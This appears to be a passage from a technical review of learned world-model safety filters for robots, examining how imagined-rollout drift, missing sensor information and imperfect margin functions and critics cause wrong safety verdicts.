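The shape of an error curve is therefore not enough to choose a model for a safety filter. Suppose one model's error starts at 0.0001 and grows exponentially, by 20% per step, while another's stays at 0.05. The first model's error is about 0.01 after 25 steps and doesn't overtake the second's until about step 34. The first model would be the better choice if rollouts were capped at 25 steps, but the worse one if they were capped at 50. Li, Xia and colleagues plot their curves for three tasks but report no growth rates, so their results don't show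 where such a crossing would occur.

They suggest that MoSim's error compounds because it computes each state only from the one before. The other three models may gradually lose information about the starting state and instead predict how the system generally behaves. This would keep their error from growing, but their later predictions would have little to do with the particular future they are supposed to predict.

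*MEND* reports prediction errors for a published DINO-WM model. On Wall, a simple navigation task, the average latent error per image patch was 1.77 after one imagined step, 2.37 after five and 2.83 after nine. The error grew almost linearly, slowing slightly from 0.15 per step to 0.12. It stayed far below the bound of kε, which would allow an error of about 16 by the ninth step. Almost two-thirds of the error at step nine was already there at step one, so improving the one-step prediction might have helped more than slowing the growth. However, nine steps are well short of the 16 to 30 in a safety filter's imagined rollouts.

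The error curves differ in shape. Error grew exponentially in MoSim and in Lambert and colleagues' unstable linear systems, and almost linearly in DINO-WM on Wall. In stable linear systems, it levelled off after a few steps.

### What a flat curve can conceal

An error curve can level off because the model is accurate or because the error has reached its natural maximum. Suppose the car is in an empty square arena two metres wide. If its imagined position is no longer related to its real one, and both are equally likely to be anywhere in the arena, they will be about 1.04 metres apart on average. The walls keep the error from growing beyond that, so the curve will be flat even though the rollout contains no information about where the car is.

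A low error plateau can also be misleading. A model that always placed the car in the centre of this arena would have an average error of only 0.77 metres. It would score better than a model that imagined a realistic drive to the wrong place, although neither would help predict a collision.

World models may do something similar through the attractor effect that Berger and colleagues described, in which rollouts are pulled towards familiar latent regions. If most of the recordings are safe, a rollout that settles in a familiar region will probably look safe too.

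Prediction error can fall during a rollout if the task becomes easier. On the spinning-body task in *SmallWorlds*, the error fell late in the rollout, probably because the body had stopped moving.

Comparing the plateau with the average distance between two unrelated states in the recordings can help distinguish these cases. If the plateau is close to that distance, the rollout no longer tracks the real state. A plateau far below it is better evidence of accuracy, although a model that always predicts an average state can also score somewhat below it. Hansen and Wang's comparison with a still picture is a similar check, because it tests whether a rollout is more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

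### Plausible motion with the wrong physics

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that compounding error is too general a description of how long rollouts fail. They think world models continue familiar patterns of position and speed without reproducing the forces behind them, such as friction and contact with the ground. They tested a published Dreamer model of a simulated two-legged walker.

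At each step of the imagined rollout, the measure uses the walker's current height and vertical speed to calculate where the walker would be next at constant speed, then squares the difference from the next imagined state. It doesn't compare the imagined motion with the real one. The average over the rollout shows how strongly forces are changing the walker's motion. Friction affects how a walker moves, so the average should change on a slippery floor.

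Schäfer and colleagues varied the friction over 13 levels from 0.1 to 1.7. In the simulator, the walking policy's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, as the gait collapsed. The measure rose for the real motion as friction fell, but the model's imagined walking was much the same at every friction level. The measure showed no trend across 64-step imagined rollouts, each started from five real observations at the friction level being tested, and its highest value was only 1.32 times its lowest.

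The claim that imagined motion simply continues the current motion is harder to reconcile with another result from Schäfer and colleagues. On normal ground, the imagined motion departed from constant speed about 180 times as much as the real motion did over 16 steps, and about 30 times as much over 64. If the rollouts of both lengths are comparable, about three-quarters of the total departure over 64 steps occurred in the first 16, so the imagined motion was jerky at first and much smoother later. They therefore base their conclusion on the missing response to friction.

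Another possible explanation for the missing response is that the five observations, which cover less than one full stride, did not show that the floor was slippery. In that case, even a perfect model could not have predicted the slip. The study also covers only one robot and one model. Over 16 steps, friction affected neither the real nor the imagined motion, so rollouts at the lower end of the published caps would be too short to show this fault.

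If the explanation is correct, restarting rollouts from recorded data would not be enough. Even over a few steps on a slippery floor, the world model would still predict motion as if friction were normal, and the critic would learn its values from those predictions. Cao and Bansal's car made this error when it entered the slippery patch.

### Where the errors concentrate

Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated in situations the recordings rarely covered, often at the edge of the region the agent had visited. They describe three kinds of error. The encoder and decoder may turn an unfamiliar maze into one from the training data, with the agent in the right place but the wrong walls around it. The dynamics may predict what usually happens next, regardless of the action. In longer rollouts, the model may predict physically impossible events, such as a ball in Pong returning to play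 after a point has been scored.

They also tested three warning signs that need no labels. The first is how much the predicted latent changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction moves during successive refinements, and the third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each sign had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error.

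Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a data coverage problem. Their training experiments partly support this. Sampling every task equally, so that tasks with long recordings no longer dominated, improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels, an 18% reduction in squared error. The finding matters for safety filters because the states just before a failure are often rare in the recordings. However, all their tasks were simulated, so the finding may not fully carry over to a real robot.

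Errors are also concentrated within each image. In *MEND*, the most suspicious fifth of the image patches accounted for about a third of the error after one step and more than 80% in long rollouts. In one maze, by step 17 the imagined agent had gone into a passage that the real one never entered. Almost everything else in the image was correct, so an average over the whole image would understate the error in the part that determines whether the agent hits a wall.

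On Wall, *MEND*'s correction of suspicious patches reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step but only 3.5% at the ninth. The method can't correct a prediction that shows the agent in an ordinary but incorrect position, because the picture itself is plausible.

### When drift changes the verdict

A safety verdict depends only on whether the value is above or below the threshold, so even a large error may not change it. If the imagined car is 20 centimetres from the real car's position but both are far from the obstacle, the verdict is the same. But an error of one centimetre can change the verdict if the car would clear the obstacle by only half a centimetre.

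The car's arena covers four square metres, and the obstacle in the middle is one metre wide. A one-centimetre error can change whether a position counts as a collision only within one centimetre of the obstacle's edge, which is 1.6% of the arena. A five-centimetre error can affect about 8%. The edge of the unsafe set lies further out and depends on the car's heading, but the same reasoning applies.

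A least restrictive filter lets the task policy continue up to the edge of the unsafe set, so the robot may spend much of its time where a small error can change the verdict. Average drift over a set of recordings is therefore a poor guide to how many verdicts will be wrong in use.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) come closest to measuring how drift affects verdicts. Their paper *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, another version of the pan-of-wax study, uses both the real pan and a simulated vehicle that can drive onto a hot plate and must not overheat. In each case, they applied the margin function to latents that included five steps of real observations. They then had the world model imagine 16 more steps, using the recorded actions, and applied the same margin function to the imagined latents. The table gives the error rates, calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect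 verdicts.

| Task | Sensors | Failures judged safe, observed | Failures judged safe, imagined | Safe states judged failed, observed | Safe states judged failed, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle | Colour | 5% | 4% | 14% | 12% |
| Simulated vehicle | Colour and infrared | 1% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Pan of wax | Colour | 0% | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Pan of wax | Colour and infrared | 1% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

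For the real pan, the margin function missed almost no failures in observed latents but about a fifth in imagined ones. The increase was nearly the same with and without infrared images. The lack of temperature information instead mainly made the colour-only model judge safe states as failed. For the simulated vehicle, using imagined latents made little difference.

Kim and colleagues also tested a model that received only colour images but learned to reconstruct infrared ones. The published error rates for its imagined latents seem to be swapped, because as printed they would mean that 16% of the states were failures, compared with 10% in every other test on the pan. If so, this model also missed about 18% of failures.

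These results are the best available evidence that imagined latents can lead to false verdicts of safety, but drift may not explain the whole increase. The margin function was trained on latents that included a current observation, and imagined latents may differ from these even when the prediction is accurate. There were also few recordings from the real pan, with only 40 held out for evaluation.

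More importantly, the test covers only the margin function, not the safety value. Suppose the wax overheats at step 10 of a 16-step rollout and stays too hot, but the model imagines this two steps late. The margin function then misses two of the seven failed states, or 29%. The lowest margin along the rollout is still negative, so with little discounting the starting state is still correctly judged unsafe. Delays like this might change few safety values, but rollouts in which the model never imagines the failure would make an unsafe starting state look safe. The published averages don't show how much of the one-fifth error rate comes from each.

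Seo and colleagues' car experiment also provides indirect evidence. Their standard filter became much more accurate when the training data contained more random drives. A better world model is one likely reason, but the extra drives also gave the critic more starting points near danger. Even the improvement due to the world model may come from fewer single impossible jumps rather than less gradual drift.

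### Latents that omit the danger

Some verdicts are wrong even though the imagined rollout matches everything in the latent state. In Kim and colleagues' simulated hot-plate task, the colour image doesn't show that the vehicle has burned until it leaves the plate. A safety policy trained with colour images alone learned to stop and stay on the plate, because the images would then never show a burn. A policy also given infrared images during training learned to drive off before the vehicle overheated.

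Ordinary accuracy scores understate this problem. On the real pan, a simple classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 87% with colour images alone and 98% with colour and infrared images together. The difference was much larger when Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label the images remove, with estimates of 22% for colour alone and 85% for both.

Missing information can also cause a failure by making the only action that would keep the robot safe look unsafe. In the colour-only model's imagined rollouts, lifting the pan led to overheating, although lifting was the way to prevent it. The critic therefore gave lifting low values, and the safety policy rarely did it. With the model that had learned to reconstruct infrared images, the policy lifted the pan in every trial, though it still couldn't judge the right moment and tended to lift too early.

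Mootz and colleagues measured how cautious a filter has to be when its latent is poor. They grouped similar latents and actions into cells and calculated the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that fall in cells also containing an unsafe one. A filter that makes only one decision per cell can't reject every recorded unsafe action without rejecting at least this share of the safe ones.

They calculated it for three designs in the ball maze described earlier. The filters evaluated the current latent and the proposed action without any imagined rollout, so drift could not affect their verdicts. Each had a threshold chosen to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. "Goals reached" is the share of episodes in which the planner got to a reachable goal.

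| Source of the latent | Overlap | Unsafe block actions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target, but the two that used the world model's latents accepted many more of the actions that were unsafe because of the movable block. Their overall false-safe rate was low mostly because they handled the walls well, and the walls never moved. A single false-safe rate can therefore look acceptable even if a filter misses nearly all hazards of one kind. The two filters also refused almost twice as many safe actions as the third, which often stopped the planner before it reached its goal.

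With no filter, the planner reached 72% of goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter with the separate safety encoder reduced the contact rates to 6% and 1% without lowering the share of goals reached. Capping rollout length or changing the discount factor would not have had this effect, because the missing information was about the present.

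### Faulty margins and imperfect values

A filter can learn the wrong verdicts even with complete information. Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the true state, including the block's position. With the same 2% target, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. Because its input was complete, those refusals came from what the classifier had learned and the strictness of the threshold.

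*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* compares two margin functions for the same simulated car and world model, one with a penalty on steep gradients and one without. Their F1 scores for recognising failures were 0.991 with the penalty and 0.981 without it. A filter using the smoother margin, the one with the penalty, kept the car safe in all 100 runs, while a filter using the other margin allowed three crashes. Without a filter, the task policy was safe in 41 runs. The margin function made some difference, but three crashes in 100 runs are too few to measure it precisely.

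The same paper shows how the critic can cause failures. The critic learns mainly from the safety policy's actions, but at run time it has to evaluate the task policy's actions, which may be quite different. For a robot arm with an open bag of sweets, a critic trained only on the safety policy's actions allowed spills in 20% of trials, while one also trained on the task policy's actions allowed fewer. Both used the same world model and margin function, so neither could explain the difference.

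Errors of this kind also occur when the dynamics are exact. Compared with the car's exact grid solution, the value learned from true coordinates was wrong almost as often as the one learned from images and imagined rollouts. Most of the wrong verdicts in that simple task would therefore probably have occurred without drift. The false successes that Hsu and colleagues counted also arose with exact simulated dynamics.

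These results come from different tasks and count different things, so they can't rank the causes. A fair comparison would start from one filter and replace one part at a time, for example using the real simulator for the dynamics or an exact formula for the margin. The drop in wrong verdicts after each replacement would show how much that part contributed, although the contributions might not sum to the total if one fault made another worse.

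### No direct test of the rollout length

A literature search found no experiment that varied the imagination cap, the world model's training horizon or γ in a latent safety filter and reported how many unsafe states the filter classified as safe. The search was narrow, so such an experiment may exist. Several studies are similar, but each lacks either a world model or safety verdicts.

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into actions. Among imagined rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, longer ones produced better policies. The world model was trained with a method meant to limit compounding error, which may be why 50 steps were still useful. But the comparison measures task performance, and a policy can perform well on average even if its world model misses rare failures.

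Schäfer and colleagues found the opposite for their walker. A policy trained with 64-step imagined rollouts reached a reward of about 400, while the published policy, trained with 15-step rollouts, reached about 955. Training with the longer rollouts was also unstable. They don't claim that the physics errors caused this, because long imagined rollouts can make Dreamer's training unstable for other reasons.

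Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, varied the horizon of a safety critic that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. Longer horizons gave earlier warning of delayed failures, but they made the critic harder to train and could make it too cautious when conditions changed. The critic was trained on rollouts from a simulator, so its labels contained no drift. This suggests that a filter trained in imagination could also get worse with a longer horizon for reasons unrelated to its world model.

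Among the studies found, only Chen and colleagues report false-safe rates for different rollout lengths. Their critic missed slightly more failures when its training targets covered shorter stretches of the future. Because their rollouts came from a simulator, the comparison measures what a filter loses by looking less far ahead, but not what it would gain by avoiding the less accurate later steps of an imagined rollout, which is the reason for capping rollout length.
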